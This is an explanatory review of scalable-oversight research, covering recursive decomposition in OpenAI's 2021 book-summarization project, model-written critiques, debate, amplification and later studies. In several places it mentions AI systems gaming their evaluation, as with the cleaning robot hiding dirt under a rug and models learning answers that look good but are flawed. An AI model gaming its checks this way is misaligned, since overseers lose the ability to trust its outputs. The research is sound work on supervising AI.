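# Recursive decomposition and model-written critiques as aids to human evaluators

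## Why human evaluation is expensive, and the first proposals to assist it, 2016 to 2020

Recursive decomposition and model-written critiques are two methods for helping people judge the output of AI systems. Recursive decomposition splits a long task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, until a person can do or judge each piece. A critique is a written comment that points out a flaw in an answer, and a critic is a model that writes such comments. OpenAI tried decomposition on summaries of whole books in 2021, then critiques on shorter summaries in 2022 and on computer code in 2024. AI developers pay people to write, compare or rate model outputs, and train their models on the results. Both methods are responses to the fact that these evaluators are slow, costly and sometimes wrong.

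### How human judgments train a model

A program can learn to play a video game without anyone watching because the game provides a score. Summaries and advice have no such score, so a person has to supply the training signal. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators first write example answers, called demonstrations, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. The model then produces two answers to the same task, and an evaluator makes a comparison by picking the better one.

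Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows, needs far more judgments than people can give. In the book project, one run lasted up to 200,000 episodes. So the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer an evaluator would pick. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that an evaluator would prefer one answer to the other. When the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split, and when they differ by one, it predicts that evaluators will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the score of its answers, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

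Mistakes in the comparisons carry over into the reward model and then into the model trained with it. If evaluators tend to prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the reward model learns to give fluent answers higher scores, and training then produces more of them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that if evaluators check answers carelessly, a model may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed.

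### Where the time goes

Human evaluation of long texts is expensive mainly because evaluators must read the material before they can judge it. Wu and colleagues timed their evaluators on single passages from books. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, comparing two summaries of it took 1.5 minutes, and writing a summary took 4 minutes. Reading therefore made up more than 60% of the time needed for one comparison, and its share grows with the length of the text. For a whole book, evaluators took over 12 hours on average to read it and a little over an hour to write the summary.

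Human evaluation also fails on specialist work, because extra time does not help an evaluator who cannot understand the material. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give machine code as an example. They add cases that even experts could not evaluate in time, such as the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the consequences appear long after the judgment is needed.

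In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named this difficulty scalable oversight. Their example is a robot that cleans offices. Its owner wants, roughly, an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend those hours on every training run. The developer instead uses a measure that is easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that by pushing the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the robot its true score on a small fraction of runs and letting it learn which easily checked signals predict that score. This makes better use of a limited number of good judgments, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose judgments are poor.

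The term has since taken on a more demanding meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Askell and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. An aid that only made evaluators faster would count as progress on the 2016 problem, but for the 2022 problem it would also have to help them judge correctly where they would have been wrong alone.

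### Three proposals from 2018

Three papers in 2018 proposed using AI systems to help people supervise AI systems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. Developers then train the model to give that answer directly. At first the model's replies are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats. The method works as long as a person with several copies does a little better than one copy alone.

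Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. That is encouraging if people are to supply the examples. But a fixed program did the splitting, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

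*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models debate each other. Each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a person decides which model said the most useful true things. If the question is where to go on vacation, for example, one model might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow the one line of dispute that the models selected as decisive, rather than weigh every fact about both places.

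The debate scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They offered only slight evidence for it. An image classifier acted as judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. People played a similar game informally with photographs of cats and dogs, and the honest side usually won. Irving and colleagues left formal experiments with people for later and worried that a judge might cling to a prior belief whatever the debaters said.

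Recursive reward modeling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, stays closest to RLHF. Developers train helper models on narrow tasks that people can judge unaided, and evaluators then use these helpers to judge a more capable model. To evaluate a model being trained to write fantasy novels, for example, people would otherwise have to read each novel, but helpers could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues cautioned that the helpers must together cover every aspect of the work, because training may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. They also noted that nobody knew whether a helper's small mistakes would turn into larger ones in the next model. OpenAI applied a simple form of this proposal in its book summaries of 2021 and its critics of 2022.

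Scalable oversight protocols have been slow to spread beyond research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using them in production.

### The assumption that judging the help is easier

All three proposals still end with a person judging a reply to a subquestion, a rebuttal or a helper's report. They save effort only if that is easier than judging the whole task. Saunders and colleagues give the example of code, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. An evaluator who searches a thousand-line program for errors has to read all of it and imagine many inputs. If a critic reports that line 212 divides by zero when the list is empty, the evaluator can look at that line and try an empty list.

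The assumption has exceptions. Leike and colleagues note that for yes-or-no questions, checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. They expect checking to become easier than answering once the model must also explain itself. In the bug example, a confirmed bug proves that the program is faulty, but if the critic finds nothing, the evaluator learns little, because the critic may have missed a bug.

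Irving and colleagues supported the assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The class P contains problems that are quick to solve, and the class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, known methods can take a very long time to find a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed trip by tracing it. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that checking is sometimes easier than solving.

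Suppose the evaluator is a quick but limited checking procedure, *H*. A model trained on demonstrations can learn only what *H* can do, which corresponds to P. If the evaluator judges answers instead, training can find any answer *x* to a question *q* that *H* would accept, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which corresponds to NP. Adding a critic changes the formula to ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where an answer *x* is good if no critique *y* of it exists that a person would recognize as valid. The evaluator then has to judge only one critique at a time, not the answer itself. Critiques of critiques add a further step, and a debate whose length may grow with the question reaches the much larger class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games with a limit on the number of turns.

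The analogy depends on an ideal critic, which finds a valid critique whenever there is one, and an ideal evaluator, who accepts every valid critique and rejects every invalid one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theoretical result also favored the honest debater by letting it compute for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. They designed new rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem, even against a dishonest debater that can use exponentially many.

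### What had been tried with people by 2020

Two studies from 2020 offer evidence on whether people can do their part of the work, which is a separate question from the theory. Ought (2020), a research organization, described one in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. When announcing the results, Owain Evans explained that Ought used human participants because it wanted to learn whether amplification and debate were viable, and it could do that without machine learning. At the time, more than 60 participants were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments.

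An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, each with supporting quotations, and a different expert added quotations that counted against it. Participants never saw the review. Each judged one step in isolation, deciding whether some quotations supported a subclaim or whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The first expert's own verdict, reached independently of the participants, served as ground truth. Ought built 51 of these arguments and, for 49 of them, gathered at least four judgments on every step, 2,722 in all.

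| What participants judged | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.55 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 0.65 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 0.69 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These numbers somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the data. Three other settings for the full arguments gave accuracies from 0.55 to 0.67. Participants' judgments of the same step also varied widely. The last two rows are too close to show that a second layer of splitting helped, and Ought did not claim that it did. The results support only the modest conclusion that people who see only fragments of an argument can sometimes tell whether it is sound.

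The errors are more instructive than the scores. One false claim held that a film was about high-school activists. Quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it, while the evidence that they were adults was scattered across the review and did not fit into a short counter-quotation. Participants also overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that the method accepted under one setting. A written critique can point out that evidence is missing, which a rebuttal made only of quotations cannot do. This is one reason to expect critiques to help where decomposition alone fails.

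Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, measured time as well as accuracy. They tested briefs that broke a claim into questions and answered them from the web. For the claim that Social Security "was basically invented" at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the brief covered what Social Security is, when Roosevelt introduced it and who devised it. Crowdworkers judged 500 claims as true, false or in between, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a brief. The researchers scored these judgments against professional fact-checkers' verdicts. These briefs raised crowdworkers' accuracy by 10% and cut their average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. Graduate-student volunteers, who checked 100 claims and were more accurate to begin with, gained 4% in accuracy and finished about 20% sooner.

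The best results came from briefs written by people who had first read the professional's published check of the same claim. Such help would not exist for a claim that nobody has checked yet. Briefs from the researchers' model helped less, and a single relevant passage from Wikipedia did not improve accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that about 45% of crowdworkers who received a human-written brief never used the search engine, although accuracy was lower without it. Skipping the search can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong.

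### Time, accuracy and reach

An aid to evaluators can succeed on one of three measures and fail on another. Time per judgment is the number of minutes an evaluator spends on one verdict, including reading. Accuracy is how often the verdict agrees with ground truth. For open-ended work such as summaries, researchers often have to create the ground truth by planting an error, called an intended flaw, and checking whether evaluators find it. Reach is how far a gain extends beyond the original test, to other kinds of task, to harder tasks, and to the model that developers train on the assisted judgments. Ought measured accuracy, Fan and colleagues measured accuracy and time, and neither study trained a model on the judgments it collected.

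Studies of critics often report the number of flaws that evaluators find, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Saunders and colleagues point out that an evaluator who reads many critiques may accept some that are invalid, and that a count does not distinguish a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one.

Even a list of real flaws can lead an evaluator to a worse choice. Suppose one summary leaves out three minor details and another invents a death. An unaided evaluator who notices one omission and the invented death will correctly prefer the first summary. If a critic then points out all three omissions, the first summary has three known flaws and the second has one, so an evaluator who goes by the count will pick the summary with the invented death.

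Saunders and colleagues had begun with comparisons, using the pooled verdict of five unaided evaluators as ground truth. Human-written critiques made a single evaluator significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques gave only a small improvement that was within the noise. The test also needed a great deal of labeling, so they dropped it and asked evaluators to look for flaws instead. The pooled verdict was an awkward standard anyway, because if all five evaluators miss an error, a critique that reveals it to a sixth will make that person look less accurate.

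## Summarizing whole books from summaries of their parts, 2021

In its first large trial of recursive decomposition, OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole books. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of how people can supervise AI on work that takes them too long to evaluate. Decomposition lets an evaluator read either a short passage or a few pages of the model's earlier summaries instead of the whole book.

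### How the recursion works

Wu and colleagues used a fixed program, not the model, to decide how to divide each book. If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly. If it is longer, the program cuts it into pieces of similar length, preferably at chapter breaks or blank lines, and applies the same rule to each piece.

Each leaf task covers about 600 tokens of the original text. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is a page or two of a novel. The model was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Composition tasks combine summaries from the level below. The lowest composition tasks combine 10 to 13 leaf summaries of at most 128 tokens each into one summary of at most 192 tokens. Higher tasks combine up to eight summaries into one of at most 384 tokens. Each step generally shrinks the text by a factor of five to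 ten.

An average book produced about 200 leaf tasks, which Wu and colleagues call height 0, and about 20 composition tasks at height 1. At up to eight summaries per task, those 20 outputs need about three tasks at height 2, and a final task at height 3 produces the summary of the book. A few books needed one more level, and shorter works need fewer. In an example from Dynamically Typed's newsletter item *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven summaries totaling 692 words, and finally one summary of 116 words.

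A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarize without knowing who the characters are. The model therefore also received its own summaries of earlier parts of the book, from the same level of the tree, with as many included as its input could hold. When it summarized pages 5 and 6, for example, its input contained those two pages and the most recent of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying the earlier text itself, but this worked less well because GPT-3's input was too short to make use of it.

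In outline, with depth counted downward from the final summary, the procedure is:

```
summarize(text, depth):
    if text is short enough:
        source = text                        # leaf task
    else:
        source = ""                          # composition task
        for each piece in split(text):
            source += summarize(piece, depth + 1)
    summary = model(earlier_summaries[depth], source)
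    add summary to earlier_summaries[depth]
    return summary

summarize(book, 0)
```

The same model carries out every step, since joined summaries are just another text to shorten. Wu and colleagues first tried separate models for leaf tasks and height 1 tasks, but a single model did better.

### Training from the opening pages outward

Training followed the usual RLHF procedure, applied to one task in the tree at a time. The model was trained first to imitate demonstrations (behavioral cloning) and then on evaluators' comparisons of summaries. Evaluators preferred summaries that covered the important points, were accurate and made sense to someone who had not read the passage. At higher levels, they also favored summaries that described larger developments over ones that listed events. They judged each summary relative to its length, so a 100-token summary had to use its 100 tokens well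 but did not lose to a longer one merely for containing less.

In a composition task, evaluators checked a summary only against the text in front of them, which a model had written. If a leaf summary wrongly stated that a character had died, a higher summary that repeated the death counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let evaluators and the model go back to the book when the lower summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because GPT-3's input limit was too small, and because it would have complicated their software and made the evaluators' job somewhat harder. Each summary was also rewarded only for its own task, whether or not it was useful to the task above it.

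Composition tasks also have a problem that ordinary RLHF on short texts does not, because their inputs are the model's own earlier outputs, which change with training. Suppose evaluators have compared height-1 summaries that the model built from leaf summaries listing every small event. If another round of training teaches the model to pick out the main event in each passage, the height-1 inputs will differ from those on which the model and the reward model were trained. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. It gets worse later in a book and higher in the tree, where more of the input depends on the model's earlier outputs. They did not measure the shift systematically, but they generally found that more training on leaf tasks led to better-rated summaries at height 1.

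They therefore started with the tasks whose inputs were most reliable. At first, evaluators worked only on the "first leaves", the 10 to 13 opening passages that feed a book's first composition task. When those summaries looked reasonable, training moved on to the "first subtree", which adds that composition task. The researchers then trained on the full tree, picking a random level and then a random task at that level. They had no fixed criterion for moving on, and did so when the model seemed good enough at the earlier tasks.

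### The test on 40 new books

GPT-3's training data included many well-known books, so a model could seem good at summarizing a plot that it was only remembering. When Wu and colleagues gave their model a Harry Potter text with many of the characters renamed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, even though he had been renamed too. For the main test, they used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-rating site Goodreads. These books came out too late to be in the training data.

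Two evaluators read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, on a scale from 1 to 7. Every model produced three summaries per book, with the text cut at different points each time, and the choice of cuts alone noticeably affected the result. The two evaluators agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summaries were better.

The best results came from a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. More than 5% of its summaries scored 6, about the average for human-written summaries according to OpenAI, and more than 15% scored 5. The model's average score was still far below the human average. RLHF clearly beat behavioral cloning alone at this size, but the gain was smaller for a model with 6 billion parameters.

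The paper's abstract gives the success rate as about 5% of books, but the results section counts summaries. The two can differ a good deal. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% of the 120 summaries is six, which could come from as few as two books or as many as six. The count of summaries is safer to quote because the evaluators rated summaries.

Fiction was harder to summarize than nonfiction. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and all six were among the eleven whose model summaries had the highest average ratings. Wu and colleagues had expected novels to be difficult because a single sentence in a novel usually describes a small action and seldom states what the story is about.

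### Why training on the full tree did not help

Models trained only on the first subtree summarized whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. The two also performed similarly on BookSum, an existing collection of books with reference summaries. The large first-subtree model scored 43.2 on a measure of words shared with the reference, and the full-tree model scored 41.5. The full-tree model was very slightly ahead on a measure that compares meaning. The last full-tree model the researchers trained at the largest size was noticeably worse than the one before it.

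Evaluators who judged only the opening of each book, and one summary built from it, trained a model that could summarize the rest, which is partly encouraging for saving labor. The results are less encouraging for using decomposition to supervise hard tasks, because evaluators' judgments at the upper levels of the tree, where they depend most on the model's help, brought no measurable improvement.

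Wu and colleagues considered several explanations without settling on one. They had done little tuning of the largest model's training settings because each run was expensive. Comparisons at the upper levels may also have been less reliable, since evaluators agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. If training moved up the tree before the lower summaries were good enough, the model would have been learning from poor judgments.

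The mix of tasks might also explain the last model's disappointing results. About a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were leaf tasks, but in a real book roughly nine-tenths are. The best full-tree model had lost some quality at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones. However, the last model got worse ratings at every level, which makes this explanation unlikely. Its reward model also had not become noticeably less accurate on the lower tasks. The researchers could not exclude a bug or bad luck in one training run. With so few runs, the result is weak evidence that full-tree training cannot work, but nothing in the project shows that it does work.

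### What gets lost between the parts

Decomposition assumes that people or models can do each part of a task separately, and that assumption often fails for books. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the leaf task did not include it, and the model's summary mentioned "her hand in marriage". An evaluator with only that passage and the earlier summaries might well have accepted the mistake.

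Supplying more of the earlier story would help with errors like this one, but not when a passage matters only because of what comes later. In a mystery, a summary may leave out the small detail that eventually identifies the murderer, and a composition task cannot restore what the summaries below it omit. Wu and colleagues also describe themes spread thinly across a book, such as a slow buildup of love or resentment. Each sign of such a theme may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, although together the signs are a large part of the story.

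A more flexible procedure might avoid some of these errors. For instance, a model that found an unfamiliar name in chapter 2 could send a query about that person and receive an answer based on chapter 1. Wu and colleagues thought learning how to split a task might ease some of the problems, but doubted it would solve them all. If a theme is spread thinly across a book, no single passage gives the model a reason to send a query.

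Errors also accumulate from one level of the tree to the next. Summaries of whole books received significantly lower ratings than summaries from any single level, where evaluators checked only one step. Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, one of the test books, is about Gifty, a scientist whose only brother died of an overdose. In one of the model's summaries, her brother Buzz dies of heroin, and a paragraph later a basketball player called Nana dies of heroin in a parking lot. Evaluators gave this summary, which treats Buzz and Nana as two people when they are the same person, a 3. A summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* scored 2. In it, a girl called Mo dies in a crash and then attends a wedding. The girl who dies in the novel is Finn, who does not appear in the summary.

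It is hard to prove that decomposition caused these mistakes, because GPT-3 also made many errors on short texts. But evaluators complained most often that the model mixed up characters, and Wu and colleagues thought that joining separate summaries probably made this worse. Evaluators also found that the model missed the main point of some books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president. Even many of the better summaries read like lists of events.

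### After models could take in whole novels

OpenAI listed the ability to work on books of any length as one advantage of decomposition. This advantage mattered less as models' input limits rose from GPT-3's 2,048 tokens to a million or more. The other advantages did not depend on input limits. An evaluator can work from short summaries, and anyone who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down the tree to a passage in the book.

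Later researchers kept Wu and colleagues' recursion but dropped the human feedback, using prompts for an off-the-shelf model instead. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) calls this method hierarchical merging and compares it with incremental updating, in which a model goes through the book in order and keeps revising one summary. GPT-4 summarized 100 recently published books both ways, and evaluators who had only the summaries marked whatever confused them. They marked 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the incrementally updated ones. The most common problems were omissions, such as a "mysterious man" whom the summary never identifies. Even so, the evaluators nearly always found the incrementally updated summaries more detailed, and they preferred the merged ones overall by only 54% to 44%.

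When Chang and colleagues increased the size of the pieces of text given to Anthropic's Claude 2 from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens, the share of summary sentences without a coherence problem rose from 79% to 91% with incremental updating but stayed at about 91% with merging. These figures measure only whether a summary makes sense by itself, since nobody compared the summaries systematically with the books.

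*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) measured how faithful model-written summaries were to whole books. The study hired 14 people who had already read some of its 26 new books, because paying people to read long books would have cost too much. They checked 3,158 claims from the summaries of five models. Every model used hierarchical merging, which summarizes pieces of a book and then merges the summaries. Claude 3 Opus received pieces of up to 180,000 tokens, longer than most of the books, so it often had the whole text at once. About 90% of its claims were faithful to the book, compared with about 78% for both GPT-4 with pieces of 2,048 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo with pieces of 100,000. The study changed the model along with the size of the pieces, so it cannot isolate the effect of splitting. However, the two GPT-4 results suggest that seeing more of the book at once was not enough to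 make a summary accurate.

The 2021 model tended to dwell on the earlier parts of a book, but later models that processed more text at once tended to favor the ending. Kim and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo gave the ending too much space, Opus in at least a fifth of its summaries. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarize 150 novels, and matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described. Human-written Wikipedia summaries covered the books fairly evenly, but most of the models favored the ending, and did so more strongly when given the full text than when given only the title and author. Uneven summaries can still be thorough, and GPT 5.4's left out fewer chapters on average (17%) than the human ones (22%).

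A model may be able to summarize a famous book without being given the text. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize 25 classics, once from memory and once with the whole book in the prompt. The summaries based on the text were usually more complete, but those from memory scored higher in some of the tests on long or difficult works, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The same two models judged the summaries only on completeness, so the comparison gives little information about accuracy.

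Merging is still used for books that exceed a model's length limit. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes it as one of two workflows for such books, with pieces of about 2,048 tokens. Errors still accumulate as summaries are merged, and Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested a remedy close to the one that Wu and colleagues had wanted but lacked the resources for. At each merge, the model received passages from the original document, in addition to the lower summaries or in place of them. They tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 on 194 recent books and 151 sets of court documents. The best system on nearly every automatic measure of faithfulness and quality used source passages, but no human readers checked the results.

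None of these later projects trained a model on people's judgments of the parts, so they do not show whether better models would have made the 2021 form of supervision work. They do offer some evidence on whether splitting makes a long summary easier to check. Hicke and colleagues used a model to match sentences to chapters, and gave it one chapter at a time because a whole novel might have caused the failures they were studying. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories* (2025) reports that when models rated a whole book in one pass, their ratings correlated poorly with those of human readers.

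*LongNovel* (2026) tested both approaches to checking. Models had to decide whether a summary of a long stretch of fiction contained errors, and half of the summaries did. The score is the average of a model's success rates on accurate and faulty summaries, so guessing gives 0.5. With about 100,000 tokens of text in a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.67, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 0.83. The researchers then cut the summaries into short segments, matched each segment to the relevant part of the novel, and passed a summary only if every segment passed. GPT-5.2 improved by only 0.01, and an older model, DeepSeek v3, fell from 0.67 to 0.50.

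The researchers attribute this to mistakes adding up, since more pieces mean more decisions. If a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound segment, a flawless summary of 20 segments will pass only about 36% of the time.

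## How much evaluator time decomposition saved

Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting training data on whole books would have taken evaluators over 50 times as long per data point as collecting it on parts of books. They projected this from how long their evaluators took on each kind of work, and never ran the whole-book version. The arithmetic is sound, but the saving depends on models writing most of the summaries in the tree and people checking only a few.

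### Where the figure of 50 comes from

One whole-book demonstration took over 12 hours of reading and over an hour of writing, or at least 780 minutes. A demonstration on a single task in the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes, including the reading. Dividing 780 by those times gives a ratio of 52 to 78, so "over 50" is at the cautious end of the range.

Wu and colleagues also estimated that the time spent on 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 different books. The real number would probably have been much lower. At 13 hours each, 2,000 books would take 26,000 hours, or more than 15 minutes for each of the 100,000 items. But evaluators usually made comparisons in sets of three, and each set took only 10 to 15 minutes. If all 100,000 items had been comparisons at 5 minutes each, the total time would have been enough for about 640 books.

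There were too few ready-made summaries to use instead. Collections taken from online study guides typically cover only a few hundred well-known books, and one that Wu and colleagues cite covers 439.

### A separate saving from grouped comparisons

For a single passage, the timings separate the reading from the work that follows it.

| Task on one passage | Reading (minutes) | Writing or comparing (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
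|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| One comparison | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Each of three comparisons | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The last row divides the time for one reading among three comparisons. With *k* comparisons per passage, each should take 2.5/*k* + 1.5 minutes, or about 2.3 when *k* is 3. Evaluators actually took only 1.8 minutes per comparison, less than a third of the time for a demonstration. Wu and colleagues suggest they were faster than expected because the three comparisons usually covered every pairing of the same three summaries, which left fewer summaries to read.

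Grouping loses some information, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will almost certainly prefer A to C. There are six ways to rank three summaries, so a set yields at most log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, while three unrelated comparisons could yield 3 bits.

Anyone who collects comparisons can spread the reading in the same way, whatever the text, without splitting a book. Wu and colleagues tested the value of comparisons on opening passages alone, with their 6-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and about 5,000 comparisons did roughly as well as imitation of 10,000 demonstrations. Each demonstration took 6.5 minutes and each comparison 1.8, so reinforcement learning required about 690 hours of human work instead of 1,080. With twice as much data for each method, reinforcement learning did clearly better and still took about 36% less human time.

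Two other attempts to save reading time worked less well. For a short time, evaluators wrote several demonstrations for the same passage, but the summaries were too similar. They also typically worked through all of a book's opening passages in one sitting, so they knew the story so far. This was a little faster, but they had then seen more of the book than the model had, and the team later listed the arrangement among its mistakes.

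### Why models had to do the lower levels

Splitting a book does not by itself make it quicker to summarize. Wu and colleagues give no total time for a tree done entirely by hand, but their timings allow a rough estimate. An average book had about 200 leaf tasks. At 6.5 minutes each, these would take about 22 hours, compared with 13 for reading the book and summarizing it in the ordinary way. A little over 8 of the 22 hours would go on reading, and the rest on writing short summaries used only as input to the next level. The 24 or so composition tasks, at 10 to 15 minutes each, would add another 4 to 6 hours. Wu and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to have people produce the inputs for the higher tasks.

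Having people check every model-written summary would not help much either. Making one 4-minute comparison for each of 200 passages would take over 13 hours.

Evaluators saved time because a model wrote the lower summaries and they saw only a small sample of the tree. In the first-subtree phase, writing demonstrations for the 10 to 13 opening passages and the one composition task would take about 75 to 100 minutes per book. Since training on the full tree brought no improvement, evaluators could have skipped the later chapters. If the model had been unable to apply what it learned from openings to the rest of a book, people would have had to sample far more of each book, losing much of the advantage over reading it.

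### A weak baseline

The factor of 50 compares decomposition with the least efficient use of a reader, who spends 12 hours on a book and writes only one summary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that writing several summaries per reading could save substantial time, although their contractors found it difficult to write distinct ones.

It is easier to get many comparisons from one reading of a book. If someone who had read a book made 48 comparisons between model-written summaries of it, the reading time would average 15 minutes per comparison. Eleven summaries would be enough, since they form 55 pairs. Forty-eight judgments about one book are less useful for training than the same number spread over many books, so decomposition still has an advantage, but its advantage over a well-organized whole-book project could be much smaller than 50-fold.

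The two kinds of data point also carry different information. An evaluator judging a whole-book summary can penalize it for leaving out the main event, but an evaluator judging composition tasks cannot do so if the summaries being combined already omit that event, even across 50 judgments. A whole-book judgment, however, gives the model little indication of which parts of a very long text it should have used. Wu and colleagues expected this to make learning much harder, and thought a whole-book baseline would probably have been infeasible with simple methods. Converting one kind of label into the other would require training both models, so the factor of 50 compares evaluator time, not how much a model learns from each approach.

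### What the quicker judgments left unchecked

Evaluators saved time on composition tasks by accepting the lower-level summaries as true, so they could notice an error made at a lower level only if it produced a contradiction.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons why schemes of this kind may fall short on tasks without a clear-cut answer. The subtasks still require judgment, and existing methods cannot recombine results that are uncertain and correlated. In the book tree, for example, if evaluators at three levels each approve a summary that repeats an error from a leaf summary, their approvals look independent but rest on the same mistake.

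To judge the final summaries, the team still needed people to read whole books. Two people read each of the 40 test books, which took about 960 hours at 12 hours per reading. In that time, people could have done about 3,800 of the tree's 15-minute tasks. Wu and colleagues also wanted to choose the best sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for the models trained only by imitation. Full-book ratings on a separate set of books were too expensive, so they picked the best setting on the test books themselves, which may have inflated those models' scores.

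Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let evaluators consult the book. The score at the top of the tree would then have measured the quality of the book summary, whereas the scheme they used measured only the last step. They thought letting evaluators consult the book would be especially attractive if the model could also answer questions about the text.

Some of the saving would remain. A summary at the first composition level covers 10 to 13 passages, so rereading all of them would add 25 to 33 minutes to a task that takes 10 to 15 minutes. Rereading a single passage would add only 2.5 minutes, but the evaluator would need to know which one to open.

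### Later tests with people

The book project had no group of evaluators who did the same work without decomposition. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) included such a group in a study of how people repair faulty programs. The study used 30 competition problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve completely. GPT-4 then rewrote each faulty program as a set of smaller functions, each with a description of its purpose, and an automatic check compared the outputs of the two versions to make sure the program's behavior had not changed. Thirty Python programmers, 11 of them experts, spent 177 hours on the repairs.

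Non-experts fully repaired 19 of the 30 programs (63.3%) with decomposition and 9 (30.0%) without it. Experts repaired 27 (90%) with it and 17 (56.7%) without it. Decomposition also made non-experts 3.3 times as fast, taking 12 minutes instead of 40 to get the programs to pass 68% of their tests on average. Experts worked 2.4 times as fast. Decomposition helped little on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes.

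The method of splitting the code made a large difference. A simple rule that turned every branch and loop into its own function produced the most and simplest pieces, but it did not help people effectively. The successful method learned from five pairs of examples that showed which of two decompositions people had repaired more efficiently, and why. Programmers who guessed which of two decompositions would be more useful, without doing the repair, were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples.

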